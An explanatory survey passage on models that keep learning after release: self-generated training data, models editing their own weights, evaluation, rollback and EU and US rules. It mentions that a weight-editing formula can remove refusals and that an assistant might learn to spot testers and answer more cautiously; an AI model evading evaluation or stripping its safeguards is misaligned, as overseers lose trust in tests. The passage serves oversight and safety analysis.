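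The type of training affects the risk. In Tan and colleagues' test with hidden codes, the model memorized none of them during RL because it could hardly ever guess one. A coding agent doesn't have to guess private details because it has read the user's files, so its own edit can contain a customer's name or a secret key. If the user keeps the edit, RL reinforces that text. The model may learn only to copy such details from files it is given, but a developer should test whether it also produces them without those files.

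Training on the user's own device, as Kongsilp proposes, keeps the conversations away from the developer, though the adapter may still contain some of them. A separate adapter for each organisation would also stop one customer's secrets from reaching another through the weights. Cursor has said it is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but it has not said whether their weights would be separate.

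Frequent updates make it harder to delete a user's data. If a company releases a checkpoint every five hours and a user asks it to delete a 30-day-old conversation, up to 144 checkpoints may contain traces of that conversation, and the company would have to repeat 30 days of training without it. It is much safer to remove names, passwords and keys before training, and to leave out conversations that users have not agreed to share.

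## Letting a model produce its own updates

In the methods described so far, people choose the training data, which weights may change and the rule for changing them. A model can also do some of this work itself. In the simplest case, it makes no choices and applies a fixed rule to whatever it is reading. In the most recent experiments, it chooses which weights to change and writes the new values itself.

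### Test-time training

Test-time training updates some of a model's weights for the input it is working on. Yu Sun and colleagues introduced the method under that name in 2020, for image classifiers. They trained a network both to name the object in a picture and to recognise how far the picture was rotated. A new image has no label for its object, but the software applies the rotation, so the correct answer to the rotation task is always available. A few gradient steps on that task adjust the layers that both tasks share, and the network then names the object.

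Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied the idea to language models and ARC, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule. Their method rotates, flips and resizes the example grids to make a small training set, then trains an adapter on it before the model attempts the puzzle. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) used this method with a 1-billion-weight Llama model on eight puzzles. The model solved none of them when it was only given the examples in its prompt, and all eight after test-time training. But the researchers had picked these puzzles because the method could solve them, so this result doesn't show how often it works.

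Some language models have a version of this built into their layers. Alongside its ordinary weights, such a layer has a small matrix W of "fast weights" that changes with every token. A common rule is:

new W = old W + β (v − old W · k) kᵀ

The layer computes the lists k and v from each token, then updates W with a gradient step of size β on the squared difference between v and what W currently returns for k. This update resembles the ROME edit, except that the model makes one for every token. A later token with a similar k partly overwrites what an earlier one stored, so the model can forget content within a single document. Many designs also shrink W slightly at each token, so that old content fades.

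The temporary changes disappear before the next unrelated input, so they do no lasting damage, but the model also doesn't retain what it learned. Keeping the changes is risky because errors can build up, as they did in Lee and colleagues' image classifier.

### Parts that update at different rates

After release, an ordinary language model's temporary calculations change with every token, while its weights stay fixed. *Nested Learning* (2025), by Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google, proposes a design with rates of change between these two extremes. It divides part of the model into blocks, and each block collects gradients over a set number of tokens before it updates its weights.

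Suppose one block updates every 16 tokens, a second every 1,000 and a third every million. During a 10,000-token conversation, the first updates 625 times, the second ten times and the third not at all. The first block picks up details almost at once but soon overwrites them. The third changes too rarely for one conversation to affect it much. Hope, the model that Behrouz and colleagues built with blocks that update at different rates, also has a component that learns its own update rule, so people no longer set every part of the update procedure.

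Behrouz and colleagues report that Hope improves continual learning and reasoning over long texts while remaining competitive as a general language model. They do not claim that it eliminates forgetting, which *Nested Learning* describes as a natural result of compression, because a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room for new information. Update rates affect what the model loses first.

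A follow-up, *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), argues that updating a model during use is not enough, because this mainly strengthens whatever the model recalls while working. Each update also reflects only the current context, so new information may never connect with the rest of what the model knows. The paper proposes an offline phase, analogous to human sleep, that moves recent learning into more permanent weights.

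*Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) summarizes the offline method as a combination of RL, extra weights, training a student model to match a teacher, and synthetic data. The extra weights provide room for new information without overwriting the old, and synthetic examples can serve as a form of replay. An offline phase also lets a company test the new weights before users get them.

Despite its similar title, *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* proposes a more limited method. Before old text drops out of its context, the model makes repeated passes over that text and stores the result in fast weights. This improves reasoning about the dropped text without slowing the answers, because the extra computation happens beforehand.

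### Models that write their own training data

SEAL, the method that Zweiger and colleagues introduced in June 2025, lets the model write the text it will train on. Training on a document itself often teaches a model little, as Shenfeld and colleagues found with their articles on natural disasters. SEAL uses RL to teach the model to rewrite a document in a form that it can learn from:

1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit.
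2. SFT trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it, and its accuracy is the reward.
4. After five self-edits for each of 50 passages, the software keeps the best one for each passage and trains the original model to write more like them.

The software discards the updated copies from step 2. The outer loop therefore teaches the model how to write useful training text, and the facts in the passages are only practice material. The last step is rejection sampling fine-tuning, which the researchers chose because GRPO and another standard RL algorithm were unstable. One round requires 750 small training runs and takes about six hours on two high-end chips.

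After two rounds, a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model was tested on 974 questions about 200 new passages. It learned each passage separately in one test and all 200 together in the other.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's implications, before RL | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
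| Passage and the model's implications, after RL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Zweiger and colleagues emphasise that the small model's text beat GPT-4.1's. When the model learns one passage at a time, the lead is only 0.7 points, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.6 points on each score. RL has a clearer effect, a gain of 7.3 points, but this shrinks to 2.8 when the model learns all the passages together. Further rounds of RL added little.

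They also let the small Llama model choose its own settings for test-time training on the ARC puzzles, including the learning rate, the number of passes and how to alter the grids. After RL, 72.5% of its 40 attempts succeeded, up from 20%. The fixed, human-designed recipe still did better, though the choice of puzzles guaranteed it a high score.

**SEAL still forgets.** In a separate test, Zweiger and colleagues gave the model a series of passages and kept each update. Accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined over eight updates, though the model never collapsed. SEAL's reward covers only the newest passage, so training doesn't discourage the model from writing text that damages older knowledge. The researchers suggest adding a penalty for such losses, but calculating it would slow a method that already takes 30 to 45 seconds per reward, because each one requires training and testing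 a model.

SEAL also needs questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues propose letting the model write its own questions, but if it misreads the passage, its questions could contain the same mistake as its training text.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers data or changes the software around the model. In SEAL, a self-edit can contain only training data and settings, and a standard optimizer then calculates the new weights.

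### Edits by a stronger model

A model can also change weights without an optimizer. In an experiment MIT researchers posted on November 2, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a small model's weights. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reportedly rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a blog post that is probably the same work, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues. A frontier model found that a small reasoning model kept repeating itself, traced the repetition to one direction in the small model's internal values, and removed that direction from two layers. It tested its edits by running the small model, with no training. The paper's description leaves out the size of the edit and the MATH-500 scores, so those figures need confirming.

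If this is the same experiment, the gain probably comes from better use of an existing ability. Removing one direction doesn't teach the model any mathematics, but it can keep the model from getting stuck in a loop before it finishes a solution. One way to test this is to sample many answers per problem from the unedited model. If that model sometimes solves the problems that the edited model solves regularly, it already had the ability.

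### A model that edits its own weights

Takehi and colleagues suggested letting a model edit itself as future work, and Fan and colleagues published an attempt at this on November 19. Fan's group gave the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 access to a copy of its own weights and asked it to improve at competition mathematics.

Each session begins with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. The model can then write code that reads and changes the weights, inspect its internal values on chosen texts, and compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. The software blocks gradients and optimizers and limits the model to 20 such runs in three hours. In the main series of sessions, the software then tests the edit on 256 reserved problems, and the model decides whether to submit or withdraw it.

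The practice answers pointed to one main fault. Nearly every answer that the model finished was correct, but many ran out of tokens first. In one case it repeated a single sentence 549 times. Several of its edits used a formula that the researchers supplied as a tool:

W′ = W − α u uᵀ W

Here u is a direction of length 1 in the model's internal values, such as the average difference between finished and unfinished answers. If a layer's output is (4, 3) and u is (1, 0), an α of 0.05 changes the output to (3.8, 3). In session 2, the model set α to 5, which would give (−16, 3), reversing the part of the output along u and making it four times as large.

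The model submitted an edit in three of the eight sessions:

| Session | Edit | Change in the final check | Accuracy on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | – | 57.2% |
| 1 | Faster fading in seven layers | +2.5 points | 57.8% |
| 2 | One direction reversed in layer 63 | +6.6 points | 61.3% |
| 8 | Slightly faster fading in 48 layers | +2.5 points | 63.8% |

"Fading" is the loss of old content from the model's fast weights. The edit in session 8 added 0.5 to the setting that controls the speed of fading in every layer with fast weights. The model's explanation was that faster fading keeps long reasoning from getting stuck. In three of the other five sessions, the model rejected every edit it tried. In the other two, it withdrew an edit after the final check showed a gain of only 0.2 points.

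With eight answers to each of the 490 problems, the improvements in sessions 2 and 8 are too large to be chance. But the final check predicted their size poorly. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points in the check, but on the new problems session 1's edit gained about half a point and session 8's gained 6.6. The check limited answers to 4,096 tokens, while the later evaluation allowed 16,384.

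**Smaller models failed.** The 2-billion-weight Qwen3.5 made no edit, and nine in ten of its attempts to run code produced errors. The 4-billion-weight model changed up to 240 sets of weights, solved nothing in its tests, and withdrew the changes at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. But each smaller model had only one session on its own weights, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. The 27-billion-weight model also withdrew its edit under that limit. All its successful sessions used the shorter limit, which the smaller models were never given. The shorter limit made tests quicker and left time for more of them.

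A second experiment gives a fairer comparison. The researchers took a copy of the model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They then asked the undamaged model to repair it. The largest model found that one matrix contained a weight 1,397 times the typical size and capped the extreme values. Accuracy on 200 problems rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage, while the smaller models' repairs did not help. Capping the damaged matrix alone would have given 55.0%, so the model's unnecessary changes to 19 other matrices lowered accuracy by 22 points. A company with a clean copy of the weights would restore that instead, but the experiment shows that the model can find a fault it was told little about.

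### New ability or fewer unfinished answers

The gains from self-editing come with a matching fall in unfinished answers. The last column below divides the share of correct answers by the share that finished:

| Version | Correct | Ran out of tokens | Correct among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 57.2% | 33.6% | 86% |
| Session 2 | 61.3% | 28.8% | 86% |
| Session 8 | 63.8% | 26.1% | 86% |

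The edited models finish more answers, and the finished ones are correct about as often as before, so the edits probably didn't teach the models much mathematics. They may have improved reasoning slightly, because the extra answers could be to harder problems. A higher token limit might also recover some of the answers that were cut off, but it would use more compute on every long answer, while the edit needs no extra compute once made. As with TinyLoRA, which trained 13 numbers, a small change can be valuable when the model already has the ability.

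### Repeated rounds and human approval

None of these experiments shows gains that build up over many unsupervised rounds. Test-time training normally discards its changes, and SEAL lost earlier knowledge when it kept its own. Fan and colleagues write that over eight sessions the accuracy of the model in use "only rises", but every session started again from the original weights. Each submitted edit replaced the previous one without being compared with it, and three edits of different quality would arrive in rising order by chance one time in six.

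People also supplied the correct answers in both SEAL and the self-editing sessions. Without those answers, a model has to judge its own work, which eventually made Kongsilp's small shopping models lose everything they had gained. A real test of whether gains accumulate would start each session from the last session's edited weights and use new problems. It would also track abilities that the updates aren't meant to improve.

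Fan and colleagues write that developers should evaluate every model that another model produces, "for safety as well as for the task", and that a person should confirm it before use. Their evaluation of the self-edited models covered only mathematics. Safety tests matter because the formula the researchers supplied can also remove refusals. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed this in 2024 by removing a single direction from several chat models.

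Each edit is a few lines of code that specify which weights to change, so a reviewer could at least read it quickly. Fan and colleagues compare an edit to a software change that programmers can inspect and reverse. But the code for session 8 only adds 0.5 to a setting in 48 layers, and nobody could tell from that how the model will respond to a dangerous request.

Zweiger and colleagues imagine a more independent agent that writes a self-edit after an interaction and immediately updates its weights. Their description has no approval step. To limit forgetting, they suggest adding a penalty to the reward, but this would cover only the forgetting that someone has thought to measure.

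## Testing, approving and undoing an update

Before approving an update, a developer needs to test the exact weights that users will receive. Tests of an earlier checkpoint are not enough, because even a small change to the weights can alter the model's behaviour. The developer also needs a way to restore the previous version if the test results turn out to be wrong.

### Why evaluations go out of date

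An evaluation covers one checkpoint, so it goes out of date once users get different weights. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gave hypothetical examples of what could go wrong if a model keeps learning after release. A coding assistant could learn hacking techniques from conversations with security researchers, so that an earlier finding of limited hacking ability no longer holds. It could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask and answer them more cautiously than ordinary ones. If the assistant then causes harm, investigators may struggle to tell whether the original training or the later learning caused it.

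Frequent updates leave little time for thorough testing. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's produces about 34 checkpoints a week (168 hours / 5 ≈ 34), so by the time experts finished a week-long review of one checkpoint, the company would have released many newer ones.

Automated tests can run on every checkpoint, but they can miss a slow decline. Suppose accuracy starts at 90% and each update lowers it by 0.1 points. On a test of 1,000 questions, sampling error is about 0.9 points, so comparing neighbouring checkpoints will not reveal the loss. After a week of 34 updates, the total loss is 3.4 points. The developer should therefore compare each checkpoint with the last one that went through a full evaluation, as well as with the one just before it.

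A model that passes every test can still fail in use. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so passing all 1,000 tests shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below roughly 0.3%. At 100,000 requests a day, that could mean up to about 300 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without a failure. These limits apply only to the tested checkpoint and to requests like the ones in the test.

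The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worries that under constant evaluation, the tests would become training data and the model would learn to pass them. A developer can mostly avoid this by testing a saved copy away from the live product and keeping the test conversations out of the training data. This is harder when outside testers use the product like ordinary customers, because the developer may not know which conversations to exclude.

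The initiative proposes limits on how far a model may drift before someone must retest it, detailed logs of what it learned, and separate weights for safety behaviour. It also suggests checking after each update whether the internal features behind refusals are still there, though it admits the tools for this do not exist yet. The results would also be hard to interpret, because in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests, the method that changed Mistral's refusal direction more also led it to give fewer harmful answers.

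### Answers that change from right to wrong

An unchanged test score can hide many changed answers. A negative flip is an answer that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sijie Yan and colleagues proposed measuring these flips in 2021, in work on image classifiers:

negative flip rate = questions that change from right to wrong / all questions

Suppose two versions both score 90% on the same 1,000 questions, but 40 answers flip in each direction:

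| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 860 | 40 |
| Old version wrong | 40 | 60 |

The negative flip rate is 4%, although the score has not changed. For a customer who had built a product around the 900 correct answers, 4.4% of them would now be wrong. The damage is worse when a workflow depends on several answers. If the old version got all ten steps of a workflow right, and each step has an independent 4.4% chance of breaking, the whole workflow has only a 63% chance of still working.

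Some flips happen by chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. To measure this, the developer can run the old version twice. If 30 answers change from right to wrong between those two runs, and another 30 change from wrong to right, the update probably accounts for only about 10 of the 40 negative flips.

Giving both versions the same questions also makes real declines easier to detect. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 questions, 55 answers go from right to wrong and 25 go from wrong to right, so the score falls from 90% to 87%. The standard error of the net change is about √(55 + 25), or 9 answers, and the net loss of 30 answers is more than three times that. If each version had been given a different set of 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been about 14 answers, and the same fall would have been much weaker evidence of a real decline.

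The developer should also read the flipped answers, because forty errors may be acceptable if they are spread over quiz questions but not if they are about drug doses. In a safety test, the developer should look for requests that the old version refused and the new one answers.

Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips by training the new classifier to match the old one's outputs, with extra weight on examples the old one had classified correctly. This resembles replay with stored logits and has a similar drawback, because keeping the new model close to the old one also limits how much it can improve.

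### Releasing an update in stages

Before releasing an update, the developer should test every version with the same questions, prompts and settings. The tests need to cover the new skill, the old abilities and safety behaviour, and the developer should set the pass marks before seeing the results. If the developer tries twenty candidates and picks the one with the highest score, part of its lead is probably luck. A second set of questions, used only on the chosen candidate, gives a fairer estimate of its performance.

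In a staged rollout, a random share of users, perhaps 1%, gets the new version first, and the share grows if nothing goes wrong. Each stage should last longer if the feared failure is rarer. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000 conversations. A product with a million conversations a day would reach 30,000 in three days with 1% of its traffic.

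A five-hour cycle is too short for this, because 1% of the same traffic comes to only about 2,100 conversations, and the failure has a 19% chance of appearing at least once among them. A developer who updates this often must either use a larger first group or accept that some rare failures will reach all users before anyone notices them.

During the rollout, the developer compares users of the new version with users of the old one over the same period, so that a holiday or a news event affects both groups equally. At least one measure should be something that training does not reward, because the ratings that helped to make GPT-4o flattering also made it look good in its trial. The software should store the checkpoint's ID with every answer, and the developer should record each checkpoint's data, settings and starting version. Without these records, nobody can trace a later complaint to the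 update that caused the problem.

Version pinning lets a customer stay on a particular version while others move to the new one. Meanwhile, the customer can run its own tests on the new version to find the negative flips that matter to its product. Pinning only delays the change, though, because providers eventually retire old versions. A pinned customer also goes without any safety fixes in the newer weights.

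Rollback means returning all users to the earlier version. It is quick only if the old checkpoint is still ready to serve, together with the system prompt and tools it was tested with. The developer should decide in advance which results will trigger a rollback and who can order one, and should practise rolling back. A practice run may reveal, for example, that the old version cannot read notes the new version has saved in a different format.

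### What removing an adapter restores

Unloading a separate adapter restores the base model's exact weights, but it does not undo what the model did while using the adapter, such as sending emails or changing records. Notes that the model wrote to a memory database remain, and the restored model may read them and repeat the mistake. The faulty version's answers may also be in the training data for the next update. Anyone who downloaded the adapter still has a copy.

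Later updates can depend on the one the developer wants to remove. Suppose a weight starts at 0, a first adapter adds 1 to it, and a second adapter, trained with the first one active, subtracts 0.5. The model worked well with the weight at 0.5. Removing only the first adapter would leave the weight at −0.5, which nobody has tested. The developer has to remove both adapters or retrain the second.

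When someone asks a developer to delete personal data, removing the adapter trained on that data takes the training out of the live model, but the developer must also delete the adapter file, its backups and any merged model that includes it.

### Proving a limit on forgetting

Testing each new checkpoint would be less of a burden if the developer could limit the damage from every possible update in advance. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do this by finding a region around the current weights in which the model is certain to keep an old ability. They call an update method safe if, for every possible new dataset D′:

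average of φ(weights after training on D′, x, y) ≤ δ

The average runs over examples x with correct answers y from the old task, and φ measures failure. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, setting δ to 0.1 guarantees at least 90% accuracy, even if an attacker chose D′.

The region is a box that gives each weight a lowest and a highest allowed value. The method makes the box as large as it can while even the worst combination of weights inside it still meets the requirement. Later training can use any algorithm, but whenever a weight leaves the box, the software moves it back to the nearest edge. With several old tasks, the weights must stay inside every task's box.

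In the spam filter, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0 after training on strangers' messages. Suppose the owner requires these messages to keep a score of at least 0.6. Their score equals *a*, so *a* must not fall below 0.6, while *b* can take any value. Training on colleagues' messages then lowers both weights until *a* reaches 0.6. After that only *b* can fall, and it settles at −0.6. The filter now scores colleagues' messages 0, as it should, and strangers' messages 0.6.

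The box for a larger network contains too many settings to try each one, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values each layer could produce. For example, if a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input is 2, the output lies between 1.8 and 2.2. Calculating these bounds takes at most four times as much computation as an ordinary forward pass.

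The bounds are always valid but often too wide. For example, if the network later subtracts that output from itself, the true result is 0, but the method treats the two copies as independent and gives a range of −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors grow as networks get deeper and wider. In a large network, the early layers may get boxes so small that those layers are effectively frozen.

The developer also has only a sample of the old task, so the calculation needs a safety margin. For accuracy, with N held-out examples and a permitted chance β of being wrong, it is:

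margin = √[ log(1/β) / (2N) ]

With 1,000 examples and a β of 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the worst setting in the box must score at least 93.9% on the sample to guarantee 90% accuracy.

The experiments used small networks or small parts of larger ones. For handwritten digits, the researchers trained a network with two convolutional layers and one final layer. For photographs, they updated only the last layer after the first task. For hate speech and sentiment, they trained a single layer on top of frozen language models. The guaranteed minimum scores on the old task stayed high enough to be useful after the update. On the new task, the updated classifiers often did about as well as classifiers trained with EWC, which offers no guarantee.

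The guarantee can restrict the weights too much for the network to learn a new task. In one test with digits, a network whose weights had to stay inside the box reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. When the researchers used sample data from that task to choose which weights needed room to change, and froze the other 82.5%, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. Without such data, the best result was 39%.

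The guarantee covers average performance on the chosen task, for requests like those in the sample. It does not cover other abilities, and it permits negative flips as long as the average holds. The method has not certified a whole language model. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a developer could use it to let other people fine-tune a model without the model losing its safety behaviour. This could work when the developer runs the training, but a person who downloads the weights can skip the step that returns the weights to the box.

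### Keeping the shipped file unchanged

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) preserves a model's compressed file rather than a score. Many people run language models in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits. Benchmark reports, security reviews and devices may all refer to that exact file, and ordinary fine-tuning replaces it.

A 4-bit file stores one of 16 codes for each weight and a scale shared by a block of weights. Together these give the stored value, and the weight's original value is lost in rounding. Suppose that neighbouring codes in a block stand for 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. A weight stored as 0.03 could then move anywhere between 0.025 and 0.035 and still round to the same code. Liu and colleagues call this interval the weight's cell and train only inside it:

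new W = stored W + M ⊙ tanh(s · BA)

B and A are two thin matrices, as in LoRA, and s is a fixed constant. M holds each weight's room to move, which is the distance from its stored value to the nearer edge of its cell, minus a margin of 1% of the cell's width. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two matrices entry by entry. Because tanh is always between −1 and 1, no weight can leave its cell. In the example, the room is 0.0049, so a tanh of 0.5 moves the weight from 0.03 to 0.03245, which still rounds to 0.03.

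The model runs on the shifted weights, so its answers change while the 4-bit file stays the same. The update is stored in a separate file of 0.1 to 0.4 gigabytes for models with 27 to 31 billion weights, and deleting that file restores the released model exactly. A third party can check the update by rounding the shifted weights and comparing the resulting codes with those in the original file. The check has to use the original scales, because a block's scale depends on its largest weight, and recalculating it after training could change the codes of weights that had not moved.

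The method taught models 83% to 99% of a set of real facts, and the check succeeded on all 24 billion constrained weights of the largest model. The check failed only in two long sequences of updates, and in each, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth update. Without the limit, 29% of the weights in an 8-billion-weight model had left their cells by the sixth update.

Keeping the file unchanged did not preserve the model's other abilities. The table shows the 8-billion-weight model's scores on four tests of science questions and common sense:

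| Test | Released model | After one update | After six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 78.7 | 78.5 | 74.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 55.8 | 56.3 | 52.8 |
| HellaSwag | 67.7 | 59.5 | 54.0 |
| WinoGrande | 68.8 | 70.0 | 64.2 |

After the first update, the 4-bit file was still identical to the released one, but HellaSwag had already fallen by 8.2 points, about four times the sampling error. The run without the limit lost about as much on HellaSwag over six updates, so staying inside the cells did not prevent this damage. In another experiment, forcing a failed training run back into the cells produced a model whose weights all passed the check but which could no longer predict text, with a perplexity of about two million.

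Each update also generally leaves less room inside the cells for the next, so the developer must eventually round the current weights into a new 4-bit file, which Liu and colleagues call a major version. They did this twice during the six updates in the table. Across their experiments, a major version changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes and lowered the average test score by about 0.8 points. Even with the two major versions, the share of new facts that the model learned in each round fell from 76% to 38% by the sixth.

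Liu and colleagues state that their check does not show what the update contains. Misleading facts would pass as easily as true ones, so the developer has to repeat every behavioural test on the updated model. An ordinary adapter that stays separate also leaves the released file unchanged and is just as easy to remove, but in-cell learning lets a third party check even the combined weights against the original file. Forcing updates into the cells also reduced the damage to predictions on unrelated text in all 16 runs where training succeeded and the researchers measured both versions. However, their research software takes twice as long to answer as the released model.

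### EU rules on high-risk systems

Whether a developer planned a change in advance also matters legally. The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or act as safety components in machinery. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must assess whether the system meets them before putting it on the market.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Under the same article, changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them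 in the technical documentation.

For example, the provider of a system that ranks job applicants could document a plan to update it each month on recruiters' corrections, with a minimum accuracy for each group of applicants. An update that follows the plan should not need a new assessment. An update that falls below the minimum would be outside the plan, and using the system to decide which employees to dismiss would change its purpose.

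Article 15(4) adds a rule about feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. If the ranking system ranks one group of applicants low, recruiters interview fewer of them, and the next update has fewer examples of their success. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible and address any loops that remain.

A company can also take on these duties for a high-risk system it did not build if it substantially modifies the system, or if it uses a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). A firm that fine-tunes a chat model to rank job applicants could therefore become a provider even if it does very little training.

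The EU has postponed these rules until December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery and medical devices (Mondaq, *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, 2026). In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Providers therefore cannot yet be sure how detailed a plan must be, or whether "regular training on user feedback" would be specific enough.

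### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include most large language models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat all of a provider's work on its own model after pretraining starts as development of the same model, so an update does not create a new one, even after release. The provider must still keep the documentation current. For the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, the provider must also keep assessing and reducing the risks.

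A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that trained the original. A common estimate of training computation, in floating-point operations (FLOP), is:

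computation ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold is about 2 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning every weight on 100 million tokens takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 50,000 times less than the threshold. A company would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The 100-million-token update is still about 800 times below the lower threshold. When a customer trains a model through a developer's online service, who controls the weights may help decide which of them made the modification.

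A company that passes the threshold must document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company must also notify the European Commission and take on the risk-assessment duties for the modified model.

The amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning on six thousand examples of insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and that would use far less computation than the threshold. The guidelines' underlying test, a significant change in systemic risk, could cover a small update that removes a model's safeguards. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers only in exceptional cases, when they use more than a third of the original computation. A company that weakens a model's refusals with a small update will therefore probably have no duties under these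 particular rules.

The European Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they are not legally binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026.

### Medical devices and frontier models in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned updates. Congress authorised it in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled medical devices in December 2024. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make and how it will collect data, retrain the model and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without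 a new application.

Suppose a plan lets a company retrain software that finds tumours in scans, provided the software still detects at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed test set. Under the plan, the company could not release a retrained version that detects only 90%. Retraining the software to look for a different disease would change its intended use and require a new application.

For planned updates, the FDA requires the manufacturer to set the tests and pass marks in advance, then test each new version after training it. The manufacturer does not have to prove that every possible update would pass. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe the FDA as allowing planned updates only if the manufacturer can show in advance that they are safe, which makes the requirement sound closer to the guarantee in their own paper than it is.

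California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This total includes the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A customer who fine-tunes someone else's frontier model with a small dataset does not take on these duties, because the law covers only developers that use, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations themselves.

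SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a new report. The law does not define "substantially modified", so a developer that updates its model every few hours can choose its own threshold.
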